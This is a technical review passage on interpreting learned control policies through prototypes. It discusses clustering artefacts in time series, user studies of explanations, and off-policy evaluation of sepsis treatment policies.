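3. Follow each class from one K to the next. For a class A at one K and a class B at another, the overlap is |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, the number of trajectories they share divided by the number in either. Match each class to the one it overlaps most.
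4. Show people the classes that persist, with the share of trajectories in each and the share that belongs to none.

Suppose ProtoHAIL puts ten services in an office class with K = 3. With K = 4, nine of them stay together and one new service joins, so the overlap is 9/11, or 0.82. With K = 5, the class still has an overlap of 0.8. The background services divide differently each time, and their best overlap is 0.4. The engineer could show the office prototype with some confidence and describe the background services as a mixture, even if K = 3 gave the best score.

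Many studies leave out K = 1, so their searches always report at least two groups. Wang and colleagues start at 2, as does *Investigation of regional variations in CO$_2$ growth rates* (2026), which tries 2 to 12 clusters with both the elbow and silhouette methods and settles on 4 or 5 depending on the year.

Testing ProtoHAIL with K = 1 would be especially useful. Its final layer usually reduces to the distance from a single point, so a policy with one prototype could in principle choose the same actions as a policy with three. If the one-prototype policy left about 8,160 cores free and caused no hot nodes, the good performance at K = 3 would not be evidence that there are three kinds of service.

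## Can patterns over time be read off a cluster's representative?

Wang and colleagues interpret ProtoHAIL's prototypes by their shapes over time. They plot the trajectories in each cluster as faint lines and highlight the prototype. In the cloud task, they identify prototype P0 as email and work services, P1 as services that no user deals with directly and that have no temporal pattern, and P2 as social media and gaming. For the airlines, they describe four trends:

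- P0 stays within a constant range.
- P1 keeps rising, with occasional drops.
- P2 responds to the environment and rises quickly.
- P3 rises smoothly.

They add a caveat that the airline data show no clear pattern, which they attribute to the fall in demand during the COVID-19 pandemic.

### What supports these readings

The cloud readings are plausible because the three prototypes match how Microsoft's services usually behave. Wang and colleagues describe this behavior before they present the clusters that ProtoHAIL found. Email and work software is busy in the daytime and on weekdays, social media and games peak in people's spare time, and monitoring and maintenance services have no daily or weekly rhythm.

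However, someone who already expects three kinds of service can easily find them in three curves. Wang and colleagues don't report how many services in each cluster are of the kind they name.

The airline readings have less support. The data cover 96 quarters, and only the last eight fall in 2020 and 2021, so the pandemic can't explain why the other 88 show no clear pattern. The random overbooking rates are a more likely reason. Rates drawn at random from 3% to 5% stay within a constant range, as P0 does, and sometimes rise for a few quarters by chance. Four random draws are in rising order one time in 24, so a series of 96 draws contains about four such runs.

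A long, smooth trend needs another source, and Wang and colleagues built one into the data by assuming that the no-show rate falls over the years. They could rebuild the dataset with a constant no-show rate and retrain. If P1 and P3 no longer rose, the trend would have come from the assumption.

### How an average loses the timing

Suppose three services have the same daily wave of CPU usage, but eight hours apart, perhaps because their users live on different continents. At hour t, service j uses this share of its requested capacity:

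$$x_j(t) = 0.4 + 0.3\,\sin\frac{2\pi(t-8j)}{24}, \qquad j = 0, 1, 2$$

| Hour | Service 0 | Service 1 | Service 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 14 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 18 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 22 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

The average is flat, so anyone who saw only the average would mistake this for a background service, even though each of the three swings between 0.1 and 0.7 every day.

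Usually the waves cancel only in part. If the peaks are spread evenly over W hours, the average keeps this fraction of the daily swing:

$$\frac{\sin(\pi W/24)}{\pi W/24}$$

The fraction is 83% for peaks spread over 8 hours and 41% for 16 hours.

ProtoHAIL shows people a real trajectory, but a real trajectory can hide the timing too. If we add a fourth service that always uses 0.4, its root-mean-square distance from each wave is 0.21, while any two waves are 0.37 apart. The constant service therefore has the smallest total distance to the others (0.64, compared with 0.95 for each wave), which makes it the medoid. A real service with no rhythm would then represent a cluster in which three of the four services have a strong one. ProtoHAIL compares embeddings instead of raw usage, so whether this happens depends on its encoder.

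The problem arises because Euclidean distance makes a series and a time-shifted copy of it appear dissimilar, as Höppner and Klawonn (2009) point out in *Compensation of Translational Displacement in Time Series Clustering using Cross Correlation*. Some clustering methods avoid this by sliding one series along the other until they match best. One of them, k-Shape, is more than ten years old, yet in *Time-Series Clustering*, Paparrizos and Bogireddy found no method, including the deep learning methods they tested, that significantly outperforms it.

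Shifting the three waves so that their peaks line up would recover their shape but discard the hour of each peak. That hour may be the main difference between work services and games, so a method that ignores it could merge ProtoHAIL's P0 and P2. Engineers also need to know the hour when deciding which services can share a server.

### Accidents in a single example

A single trajectory preserves the timing of its own peaks, but it also includes random variation that the rest of the class doesn't share. Suppose all the services in a class follow the same daily rhythm, and each hour's usage varies randomly around it. If the variation is normally distributed, about 4.6% of hours are more than two standard deviations from the rhythm. A highlighted curve covering two weeks, or 336 hours, would then contain about 15 random spikes and dips that look like features of the class.

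Averaging ten services would reduce this random variation to about a third, as long as the services vary independently. But the average may blur the timing, and a single example may add false detail, so an engineer has to choose one or show both.

### Short and coarse records

The cloud data cover two weeks, which is 14 daily cycles but only two weekly ones. If a service is quiet on both weekends, it may have a weekly rhythm, or it may have had two unrelated lulls a week apart. Having 30 services doesn't solve this if their records cover the same two weeks, because one public holiday or outage could affect many of them at once. Two weeks is also too short to show a monthly event, such as a payroll run, repeating.

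The individual trajectories may be even shorter. Wang and colleagues write that 20 steps are almost a sixth of the average trajectory, so the average is about 120 steps. If this figure applies to the cloud task, where data points are an hour apart, a typical trajectory lasts five days and might not include a weekend.

Keeping only each hour's peak usage hides changes within the hour. Suppose a maintenance job uses 90% of its capacity for two minutes of every hour and 5% the rest of the time. Its average usage is about 8%, but its hourly peak is always 90%, the same as for a service that is busy all day. Both would appear as flat lines. ProtoHAIL's class "without a temporal pattern" may therefore include services with strong rhythms shorter than an hour. Wang and colleagues write that background services do have patterns, which come from how their teams configure them.

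The airlines' quarterly totals have the same effect. The last quarter combines the Thanksgiving and Christmas rushes with the quiet weeks in between, and each yearly cycle has only four data points.

### Whose pattern is it?

A real daily pattern can come from the environment, the demonstrator or the policy. Suppose the heater in the house from the first section comes on at six every morning. The house may be coldest then, so any thermostat would switch the heater on. Or the careful householder may turn the dial at six out of habit, even on mild days. A network trained on these recordings might respond to the temperature, the clock or both. If every recorded morning was cold, we can't tell from the recordings alone which it responds to.

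In the cloud task, customers' actual usage stands in for the expert's action, so the demonstrator's pattern is the same as the environment's. The daytime peak in P0 shows when people use email, but it isn't evidence that anyone decided to allot more capacity during office hours. Hu and colleagues warn that clusters can follow the environment instead of the policy, and the two can't be separated with these data.

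The learned policy could also have a pattern over time that isn't in the expert data. For example, it might raise a service's ratio an hour late every morning because it responds only after usage has started to rise. Prototypes drawn from the expert data can't show this delay, so an engineer would have to run the policy and plot the ratios it chooses.

### Patterns that the method creates

Clustering can produce a pattern that isn't in the data. The best-known case involves *sliding windows*. *A Review of Subsequence Time Series Clustering* (Zolhavarieh, Aghabozorgi and Teh, 2014) distinguishes clustering a set of whole series from clustering pieces of one long series. To get the pieces, an analyst usually slides a window of w steps along the series, one step at a time. A series of m values gives m − w + 1 windows, and each window shares all but one of its values with the next.

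In 2003 and 2005, Keogh and Lin reported that clustering such windows is meaningless, because the resulting centres hardly depend on the data. Chen writes in *Useful Clustering Outcomes from Meaningful Time Series Clustering* that they found the results for distinct series to be indistinguishable. The centres also varied a lot between runs of k-means on the same series.

Alexeev, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *On the clustering behavior of sliding windows*, repeated one of Keogh and Lin's experiments. The data consist of 30 noisy examples, each 128 steps long, of three shapes: a plateau, a gradual rise with a sudden drop, and a sudden rise with a gradual drop. Alexeev and colleagues joined the examples into one series of 3,840 steps and used k-means to sort all its 128-step windows into three clusters. All three cluster centres were nearly perfect sine waves and looked like none of the examples.

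Part of the explanation is simple arithmetic. Let μ(t) be the average value at position t over all n windows. The averages at two neighbouring positions use the same values except for one at each end, so

$$\mu(t+1)-\mu(t) = \frac{x(t+n)-x(t)}{n}, \qquad n = m-w+1$$

A year of hourly heater settings gives 8,737 overlapping windows of 24 hours. Neighbouring positions in the average window therefore differ by at most about 0.0001, even if the heater comes on at six every morning. The cluster centres, weighted by cluster size, must average to this almost flat line, so if one centre has a bump, the others must have dips that cancel it.

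*Theoretical basis for subsequence time-series clustering* (Idé, 2006) explains where the sine waves come from. If a series is nearly periodic, one frequency dominates it. As the window slides along, the differences between individual examples largely cancel and the dominant frequency remains, so k-means effectively clusters copies of one sine wave with every possible starting point. With three clusters, the best centres are a third of a period apart, whatever the other details of the data.

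Alexeev and colleagues attribute the variable results to symmetry. Shifting all the centres along the wave by the same amount gives an equally good clustering, just as k-means can divide a round cloud of points equally well at any angle. The random starting points determine which of these equivalent solutions k-means finds.

Ohsaki, Nakase and Katagiri (2009), in *Analysis of Subsequence Time-Series Clustering Based on Moving Average*, instead attribute the sine waves to the method's similarity to a moving average, which smooths a series. Idé had already rejected simple smoothing as the cause, because sine waves can also appear when the data are a random walk, a series that moves up or down at random at each step. Smoothing can explain why fine detail disappears, but not, by itself, why three centres end up a third of a period apart.

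### Windows that are too short or too long

Alexeev and colleagues found two other failures. They took the logarithm of Apple's share price on 10,590 trading days and sorted all the 100-day windows into ten clusters. Every centre was nearly flat. The clusters separated periods of low prices from periods of high prices and did not reveal typical movements over 100 days. Their theorem guarantees flat centres for a random walk only if the window is much shorter than the cube root of the series' length, which is about 22 days here, so the effect extends beyond the cases the theorem covers.

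Long windows fail differently. Alexeev and colleagues generated 1,000 random walks of 100 steps and sorted the windows into three clusters. When the window was a large part of the series, the clusters were often just consecutive stretches of time. For a random walk with steps of unit variance, the expected squared distance between windows that start at steps s and s′ is

$$E\lVert x_s-x_{s'}\rVert^2 = w\,|s-s'|$$

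The distance depends only on how far apart the windows start. So the best clusters, on average, are the first, middle and last thirds of the windows, which an analyst could predict without looking at the data. Labels like "early growth", "transition" and "maturity" would then sound reasonable for almost any series.

### Attempts to make window clustering work

Zolhavarieh and colleagues describe the problem as unsolved until 2011, when researchers began to publish proposed solutions. *Cluster-based stability evaluation in time series data sets* recounts an earlier reply by Chen, who changed the distance measure and argued that the right one can give meaningful clusters.

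Another reply, Denton's *Density-based Clustering of Time Series Subsequences*, replaces k-means with a search for shapes that occur more often than they would in a random series. For windows of eight time steps, the method lists all 128 random walks that move up or down by one between steps. It then weights the real windows so that random walks alone would produce almost no peaks in density. A shape counts as a cluster centre only if its peak still rises above a threshold. Denton found centres that were specific to each dataset, but tested only these short windows.

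Sliding windows also create duplicate centres. Denton notes that a pattern shorter than the window appears in several positions, each of which can produce its own centre. Denton's method removes the duplicates afterwards by shifting the centres and comparing them. *QSMP (2026)* describes a newer method that allows small shifts when comparing windows and gives less weight to windows that contain only fragments of a pattern.

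### Whether the result applies to trajectories

Keogh and Lin's result doesn't apply to all time-series clustering. *Implementation of the Cylinder-Bell-Funnel experiment* generates 90 noisy copies of the same three shapes and clusters them as whole sequences, which works as expected. Each sequence starts at the same point in its pattern, so averaging doesn't mix different positions. ProtoHAIL also clusters whole trajectories, so the result is no reason to dismiss its prototypes. But its trajectories also need a common starting point. If one service's record starts at midnight and another's at noon, a step-by-step comparison matches night with day.

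Segments that don't overlap are safer than sliding windows, but it still matters where the record is cut. If an engineer cuts an hourly heater record into 24-hour segments, every segment starts at the same hour. With 20-hour segments, the first starts at midnight and the next ones at 20:00, 16:00, 12:00, 08:00 and 04:00, then midnight again. A daily sine wave would cancel out when averaged over many of these segments. Cutting the record at events, such as the moment the heater comes on, avoids this cancellation but loses the time of day unless the state records it.

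The sepsis system from Jiang and colleagues is closer to the problem case. At each step its encoder reads the latest four states, so consecutive inputs share three of them. The sine-wave result doesn't carry over directly because, unlike k-means on raw windows, the system also trains its embeddings to predict doses and shows real segments instead of averages. Still, several of its 25 prototypes could show the same episode one or two hours apart, and an engineer could look for such copies by shifting the segments and comparing them.

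### Showing what a prototype leaves out

People can misread a prototype because they see only the case that fits best. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, argue that prototypes alone are rarely enough to convey a complex dataset. Their method, MMD-critic, selects both prototypes and *criticisms*, which are examples of what the prototypes fail to capture. In a pilot study, people found the selections useful for understanding the data.

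Criticisms would help with the cluster of three waves and a constant service. The prototype is the flat line, and any of the three waves could be a criticism. Seeing just one would show people that "no daily rhythm" doesn't describe the whole class.

A criticism can mislead as well. The 20-hour day in the first section's cluster of heater days would be an obvious criticism of the 3-hour medoid, and people might conclude from it that the household sometimes heats all day. But that day happened only because someone left a window open. A display should therefore report how many members resemble each criticism, since one such day in a cluster of five is an oddity, while 40 in a cluster of 100 suggest that it contains two kinds of day.

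### Tests for a pattern over time

A *spread band* is the easiest check. At each hour, it shows the range that contains most members of the cluster, such as the middle 80%. For the three shifted waves, the average is flat, but at 10:00 the members range from 0.10 to 0.55, so the band is wide. Three constant services would have a narrow band. But people can't tell from a wide band whether the services have shifted rhythms or vary at random, so they also need to see individual curves.

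Several randomly chosen members are more informative than one selected example. If 30% of the members of a large cluster follow a different rhythm, a random sample of five will include at least one of them 83% of the time.

*Autocorrelation* tests whether a member repeats itself. It compares a series with a copy of itself shifted by L steps:

$$r(L) = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T-L}(x_t-\bar{x})(x_{t+L}-\bar{x})}{\sum_{t=1}^{T}(x_t-\bar{x})^2}$$

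Here T is the length of the series and x̄ is its average. An analyst should calculate r(L) for each member before averaging. Over two weeks, each of the three shifted waves has an autocorrelation of 0.93 at a lag of 24 hours, because the measure doesn't depend on when the peak occurs. These autocorrelations would reveal the daily rhythm that the average hides.

The weekly rhythm is harder to test because a perfectly daily wave also repeats after 168 hours, or seven days. The analyst has to check whether usage matches better after seven days than after six or eight, adjusting for how many pairs of hours each lag has. With two weeks of data, only half the hours can be compared with the same hour a week later.

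*Surrogate data* show how strong a pattern could be by chance. The analyst scrambles the timing, repeats the whole procedure, including the clustering, and measures the pattern again. If 9 of 999 scrambled datasets produce a pattern at least as strong as the real one, the p-value is (9 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.01. The scrambling has to destroy the pattern in question and leave other structure in place:

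| Claim | What to scramble | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Each service has a daily rhythm | The order of five-hour blocks | Most of the similarity between neighbouring hours |
| Services in a class peak together | The starting hour of each service, moved in a circle | Each service's own rhythm |
| Weekends differ from weekdays | The order of whole days | The rhythm within each day |

Shuffling single hours would be too easy a test. Denton notes that successive values are related in most real series, so almost any real series would look patterned next to completely random values. Denton's method therefore uses random walks for comparison.

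*Held-out periods* test whether a pattern lasts. The analyst calculates a class's typical week from some of the data and uses it to predict later weeks. The pattern is useful only if it predicts them better than a constant does. For Microsoft's services, this would require a few more weeks of recordings. For the airlines, the analyst could fit the trends up to 2012, test them on 2013 to 2019, and report the pandemic years separately. This test would detect trends that end, but not a trend produced by an assumption that affects the whole dataset.

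None of these checks shows whether the policy itself uses the time. To test that, an engineer can *shift the clock input*, for example by setting it to noon at six in the morning. If the heater setting stays the same, the policy isn't using the clock directly. If the setting changes as it normally would at noon, the policy has learned a schedule. The engineer can then restore the clock and shift the temperature readings instead.

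ProtoHAIL would need both kinds of shift, because Wang and colleagues write that its state includes temporal features, which they don't list, and recent usage also indicates the time of day. Shifting the clock feature alone might leave the ratios unchanged even if the policy follows the daily cycle closely. A large shift also creates a situation that never occurred in training, such as a clock reading noon with midnight usage, so the policy's response may mean little. Daylight saving time is a more realistic test because it shifts the clock by an hour relative to the sun.

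### A controller with built-in seasons

The alternative to discovering patterns over time is to supply them. *Temporal Prototype-Aware Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) does this for electricity networks with rooftop solar panels, where strong sun can push the voltage too high and heavy evening demand can pull it too low. Its controller, TPA, tries to keep every point in the network within 5% of the standard voltage by adjusting the solar inverters' *reactive power*, which shifts voltage without delivering energy.

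TPA has 24 prototypes, six for each season. An LSTM creates each prototype's starting vector from a full day of demand and solar output data. The controller also receives the current season as an input. During training, one loss rewards it for identifying the season, another pulls each situation towards a prototype of its own season, and a third pushes each situation away from the prototypes of other seasons. A "summer" prototype is therefore linked to summer by design. Each training run lasts only half a day, so the controller couldn't have discovered the seasons from a single run.

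TPA chooses an action by combining the encoded situation with the most similar prototype, which gives that prototype a direct role it doesn't have in ProtoHAIL. But the encoded situation already includes the season and recent actions, so the controller could adapt to the season without relying much on the prototype.

Xu and colleagues measured the percentage of time that all voltages stayed within the limits on a network with 322 connection points. They built TPA on MADDPG, a reinforcement learning method. T-MADDPG adds a transformer, a neural network that learns which inputs to combine.

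| Controller | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 80.1 | 74.6 | 92.7 | 96.7 | 86.0 |
| T-MADDPG | 87.8 | 83.3 | 96.2 | 97.1 | 91.1 |
| TPA, random starting prototypes | 89.5 | 85.6 | 97.1 | 96.4 | 92.1 |
| TPA | 92.7 | 91.1 | 98.4 | 99.0 | 95.3 |

Initializing the prototypes from real days instead of random vectors added 3.2 points overall and 5.5 in summer, the hardest season. The random vectors also received season labels during training, so this comparison shows the benefit of better initialization, not of seasonal prototypes. Removing the prototypes made the controller worse and less stable. Removing the season labels did less harm than removing the controller's memory of recent actions, so much of what TPA learned about time concerns the last few minutes rather than the time of year.

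Xu and colleagues also froze the prototypes trained on the 322-point network and used them in a new controller for a 141-point network. This controller did as well as one with its own prototypes, which they attribute to seasonal patterns that don't depend on a network's layout. The result is weak evidence for that explanation, because plain MADDPG already kept the smaller network within limits 98.2% of the time, compared with 98.7% for TPA. The encoder could also have adapted to whatever fixed vectors it received, as it did in the digit classifier with random prototypes. A controller with frozen random vectors would have been the right comparison.

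Xu and colleagues leave interpretability to future work and don't report which prototypes the controller selects in each season. They could test this more easily than Wang and colleagues could, because their controller takes the season as a separate input. Giving it a winter label on a July afternoon would show whether it switches to a winter prototype, and whether that changes what the inverters do.

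## Do prototypes help people predict, check or correct a policy?

People could use prototypes to predict what a policy will do, to check a claim about it before adopting it, or to correct it. High accuracy or reward doesn't show that prototypes help with any of these, so researchers have to test them with people, which few have done.

### Predicting when a car will fail

Kenny and colleagues included an early user study in their 2023 paper on PW-Net, the wrapper that explains an agent with example states chosen by a person. They found that PW-Net led to better trust calibration and task performance than standard explanation methods or no explanation. People with calibrated trust rely on an agent when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong.

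Vamshi and Yang tested their automatically chosen prototypes on the driving game Car Racing. It is one of only two of their six tasks whose states people can view as pictures, and non-experts can easily judge driving. One group of 25 people saw a prototype picture for each type of action. Another 25 read that the car had learned from millions of simulations to finish the track as fast as possible, but that "no explanation is available".

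Both groups rated the same 20 scenes on a five-point scale for whether the car would drive safely. The car drove safely in all ten scenes from the ordinary game and failed in all ten from a modified game with new types of road and red obstacles. The groups gave similar ratings to the ordinary scenes. On the modified scenes, the group with prototypes rated more accurately, while the other group overestimated the car's safety.

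This is encouraging, but the prototypes showed ordinary road from the unaltered game, so they may have helped simply by making the red obstacles look more alarming. Every altered scene ended in failure, so a participant who distrusted anything unusual would have judged all 20 scenes correctly without understanding the policy. To rule this out, the study would need to include altered roads that the car handles well and ordinary bends where it crashes.

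The groups were also small, with 25 people each. Each person rated ten altered scenes, but one person's ratings tend to resemble each other, so the 250 ratings per group carry much less information than 250 independent ratings would. A study of this size would miss a true difference between groups of half the standard deviation across people more than half the time. The groups' similar ratings of familiar scenes are therefore weak evidence that prototypes make no difference for such scenes. Vamshi and Yang plot the ratings but report no significance test.

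Comparing a prototype display with no explanation can show whether the display helps, which is useful to an engineer deciding whether to add one. It can't show that the choice of prototypes matters, because randomly chosen pictures of ordinary driving might have worked as well. It also can't show that the prototypes match how the policy chooses its actions, since people can guess better for unrelated reasons.

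*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018) describes a more demanding design in the game Pong. The control group is told that "this policy wins in 95% of cases", and the other participants see states in which the policy's choice of action matters most. Everyone then decides, state by state, whether to take control from the policy. Unlike a safety rating, these decisions measure what a supervisor would do. Taking control counts as correct if the participant considers the state critical and the policy either doesn't treat it as critical or chooses the wrong action.

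Vamshi and Yang also asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how well each prototype represented its action. For acceleration, their automatic prototypes scored about as well as the ones people had chosen for PW-Net. For the other actions, participants slightly preferred the human choices, though Vamshi and Yang consider the differences marginal. These ratings don't measure whether prototypes help people predict the policy, since a picture can look like a typical moment for braking without helping anyone predict when the car will brake.

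*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates these two qualities. Three developers of a training environment for the board game Diplomacy rated 54 hypotheses about language-model agents without knowing which method had produced each one. They judged whether they could easily apply each hypothesis to new examples and whether they would want to explore it further. The researchers tested separately whether the hypotheses were useful for prediction. Vamshi and Yang could have separated the two qualities too by giving a third group the human-chosen prototypes and the same 20 scenes.

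### Clips of important moments

Researchers have done more user studies on *policy summaries*, which show people a few selected moments or runs. One of the best-known methods is HIGHLIGHTS, from 2018. It scores each state s by how much the choice of action matters there:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Here Q(s,a) is the expected total reward after the agent takes action a in state s. Suppose that on a freezing night in the heated house, the expected reward is −2 with the heater at full power and −50 with it off, because the pipes may burst. The importance is 48. On a mild afternoon the rewards might be −1 and −2, for an importance of 1. HIGHLIGHTS would show the freezing night, while a prototype display would probably show the mild afternoon, because mild afternoons are more common. Summaries like HIGHLIGHTS usually include the steps around an important state for context (*A Survey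 of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) reports that such summaries have helped people judge what agents can do and predict their behaviour. However, people's interpretations depend heavily on which examples they see. The same is likely true of prototypes, because a different encoder or K can change the examples.

Admoni and colleagues replace the clips with text. Their program describes what an agent sees and does in 50 runs, and a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, summarises the descriptions. They tested it on seven agents in small grid worlds. Of the three that had to unlock a door, one had a wide view, one saw only a 3 × 3 area, and one acted at random. People preferred the text to clips from HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a version of HIGHLIGHTS that also selects for variety, and identified the agent at least as well from the text.

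The program generates ten summaries, computes an embedding for each, and shows the one that is fifth closest to their centroid. Admoni and colleagues found that the summaries nearest the centroid tend to be too general, while distant ones describe details of particular situations. Prototype systems always show the nearest example, so they may also favour examples that are too general.

Clips can help people form a hypothesis but leave them unable to test it. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) compares HIGHLIGHTS with ASQ-IT, a tool that lets people search for clips of the behaviour they want to see. Four of the five HIGHLIGHTS users correctly guessed what triggered an agent's behaviour after watching two videos, compared with two of the eight ASQ-IT users. With groups this small, HIGHLIGHTS would lead by at least this much about 9% of the time by chance alone.

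The HIGHLIGHTS users had more trouble afterwards. All five felt they had no control over what they saw, and four found it hard to confirm or reject their hypotheses. Three became less confident because they couldn't find a useful clip. The ASQ-IT users who became less confident had a much better reason, because they had seen something that contradicted their hypothesis. A prototype display has the same weakness as HIGHLIGHTS if people can't search the rest of each cluster.

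Separate summaries can also hide how behaviours combine. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), people answered questions about teams of robots, such as which robots were most likely to do a task. They gave more correct answers with a summary of how the team coordinates than with a separate graph for each robot. The separate graphs may mislead people because each robot's most likely sequence of tasks might not be part of the team's most likely plan. Similarly, three separate prototype curves for cloud services don't show how often the services on one server peak together.

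### When a familiar example misleads

A prototype can make people too confident if a new situation resembles it but the policy acts for a different reason. MIT researchers and the self-driving car company Motional saw this kind of mistake while testing CW-Net, which explains a car's decisions with concepts such as "close to cyclist". Kenny and Shah, who had developed PW-Net together, also worked on CW-Net, which appeared in *Nature* in September 2026.

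MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes a test on a private track. The car always stopped when it approached a cyclist, so the safety driver assumed it had detected the cyclist. CW-Net's explanations showed that the driving model wasn't properly set up to detect cyclists and had chosen a path that would have caused a collision. The car stopped only because its emergency brakes came on when it got too close. Knowing this, the driver could slow down or take over earlier.

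A prototype of the car stopping for a cyclist would probably have reinforced the driver's mistake, because it would have shown the same reassuring outcome. Even a real, typical trajectory can mislead people this way.

CW-Net also improved people's predictions in online studies. The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports one study of 9 experts from Motional and 30 non-experts, and another of 99 participants. The larger study compared concepts with information about speed and steering, a harder baseline to beat than no explanation. But CW-Net explains with named concepts rather than past cases, so its success isn't evidence for prototypes. The studies also didn't establish whether better predictions prevent crashes.

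People are often poor judges of whether they have understood an explanation. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore recommends tasks with a correct answer, such as predicting an agent's next action or identifying its goal. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) asked 100 people to choose the goal they thought an agent was pursuing. Many were highly overconfident, and confidence was only weakly related to accuracy. So if doctors or engineers report that prototypes helped them understand a policy, this is weak evidence that they can predict what it will do.

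Some evidence goes against the worry. Kenny and colleagues found that PW-Net improved trust calibration, and in Vamshi and Yang's study, the people without prototypes were the overconfident ones. But the policy failures in Vamshi and Yang's study came with visible warning signs, and none of the 20 scenes included the dangerous case, which is a failure in a scene that closely matches a prototype.

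### Checking a treatment policy against past patients

People have to check a medical policy before they can safely try it, so they estimate its value from old records. Matsson and Johansson studied a case in which the standard estimate was plainly wrong. They compared doctors' treatment of sepsis with two other policies. One was a copy of the AI Clinician, a 2018 system that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors. It sorts patients' conditions into 750 states and picks the treatment with the highest expected reward in each, counting survival as 100 and death as −100. The other, the zero-drug policy, never gives either treatment.

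They used *weighted importance sampling*, which averages past outcomes but gives more weight to patients whose treatment fits the new policy:

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here r_i is patient i's outcome, and w_i is the patient's weight, the product of the new policy's probabilities divided by the doctors'. The estimates suggested that both policies were better than the doctors, and that treating nobody was best.

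An imaginary group of 100 patients shows how this can happen. Doctors give no drugs to the 60 who are mildly ill, and 57 of them survive. They always treat the 40 who are severely ill, and 28 of them survive. If each survival scores 100 and each death scores −100, the doctors' policy is worth (8,500 − 1,500)/100, or 70. The zero-drug policy gives every drug a probability of zero, so the 40 treated patients get a weight of 0 and the other 60 each get a weight of 1. Its estimated value is (5,700 − 300)/60, or 90, which is higher only because the estimate leaves out the sickest patients.

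The estimate needs *overlap*, which means that doctors must sometimes give every treatment that the new policy might recommend in the same situation:

$$p_\pi(a \mid h) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; p_\mu(a \mid h) > 0$$

where h is the patient's history, a is a treatment, π is the new policy and μ is the doctors' policy. In the example, nobody leaves a severely ill patient untreated, so the records contain no information about what would happen.

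An analyst can tell from the weights alone that something is wrong, because they average 0.6 when they should average about 1. But the analyst can't tell from them which kind of patient is missing. Matsson and Johansson point out that a combination of patient and treatment that doctors avoid almost never appears in the records, so there is no unusual weight to notice.

Their ten-prototype model of the doctors was less accurate than an ordinary recurrent network, but its probabilities were about as realistic, with a calibration error of 0.0057 against 0.0056. Matsson and Johansson plotted the heart rate, blood pressure, organ-failure score and doses of four of the prototype patients. They also compared what the doctors and the other policies would do next for such patients. They found three kinds of problem:

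| Prototype patients | What doctors do with similar patients | Conflicting policy | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, treated aggressively | Seldom withhold drugs | Zero-drug: no treatment | Leaves out most of these patients |
| 7, relatively healthy | Usually give no drugs | AI Clinician: fluids | Gives a few patients very large weights |
| 6 and 9 | Never combine moderate fluids with a low dose of vasopressors | AI Clinician: this combination | Contains no evidence about the recommended treatment |

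They also divided each policy's estimated value among the prototypes:

$$V(\pi) = \sum_{j} V_{j,t}(\pi)\, p(J_t = j)$$

Here V_{j,t} is the expected outcome for patients assigned to prototype j at step t, and p(J_t = j) is the share of patients assigned to it. Assignment can be partial, so a patient with similarities of 0.6 and 0.2 to two prototypes, and 0 to the others, counts as three-quarters of a case for the first and one-quarter for the second.

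For the imaginary patients under the doctors' policy, the mild cases contribute 0.6 × 90 = 54 and the severe cases 0.4 × 40 = 16, for a total of 70. In the zero-drug estimate, all 90 comes from the mild cases. A treatment policy can't change how ill patients are when they arrive, so the absence of severe cases at the first step shows that the estimate is wrong.

In the real records, only prototypes 1, 7 and 9 contributed at the first step, because most patients were still relatively healthy. For patients like prototype 9, both the AI Clinician and the zero-drug policy seemed better than the doctors. Eight hours later, the AI Clinician seemed worse than the doctors for patients like prototype 9 and slightly better for patients like prototype 6. But that advantage may not be real, because for prototype 6 the AI Clinician recommends a combination that doctors never give.

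Leaving all sepsis patients untreated is clearly a bad policy, even without prototypes to show it. The prototypes were more useful for checking the AI Clinician, where the gaps in the evidence were less obvious. But Matsson and Johansson interpreted the prototypes themselves, so their experiments don't show whether a doctor would notice the same problems. The experiments also don't show whether the ten prototype patients would work better than a list of situations in which the policies disagree.

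### From prototypes to decision trees

Prototypes helped Matsson and Johansson find recommendations that the records couldn't support. Matsson, Rao and colleagues later tried to avoid making such recommendations in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025). They fit a decision tree to doctors' choices, using a series of yes-or-no questions to group patients whom doctors treat alike. The new policy recommends the most common treatment in the patient's group. A looser version selects from the k most common treatments, in proportion to how often doctors choose them.

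They give two reasons for this approach. One is that doctors can follow the questions in a tree, and each patient belongs to exactly one group, whereas a patient can partly resemble several prototypes. The other is that the records contain many patients who received the recommended treatment, so the policy is easier to evaluate. They measure this with the *effective sample size*:

$$ESS = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

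If 100 patients have equal weights, the effective sample size is 100. If one patient has 99% of the weight, it is about 1. The results for sepsis, averaged over 50 ways of splitting the data, were as follows:

| Policy | Estimated value | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' practice | 71.6 | 2,297 |
| Most common treatment | 74.1 | 64 |
| Three most common treatments | 75.1 | 629 |
| Best outcome among the three most common | 85.3 | 6.9 |
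| Deep Q-learning (reinforcement learning) | 89.3 | 1.7 |
| Random treatment | 97.9 | 1.6 |

Choosing treatments at random has the highest estimated value, but that estimate is based on an effective sample size of fewer than two patients. For rheumatoid arthritis, the effective sample size was 406 for the most common treatment and between 3 and 7 for four policies trained by reinforcement learning.

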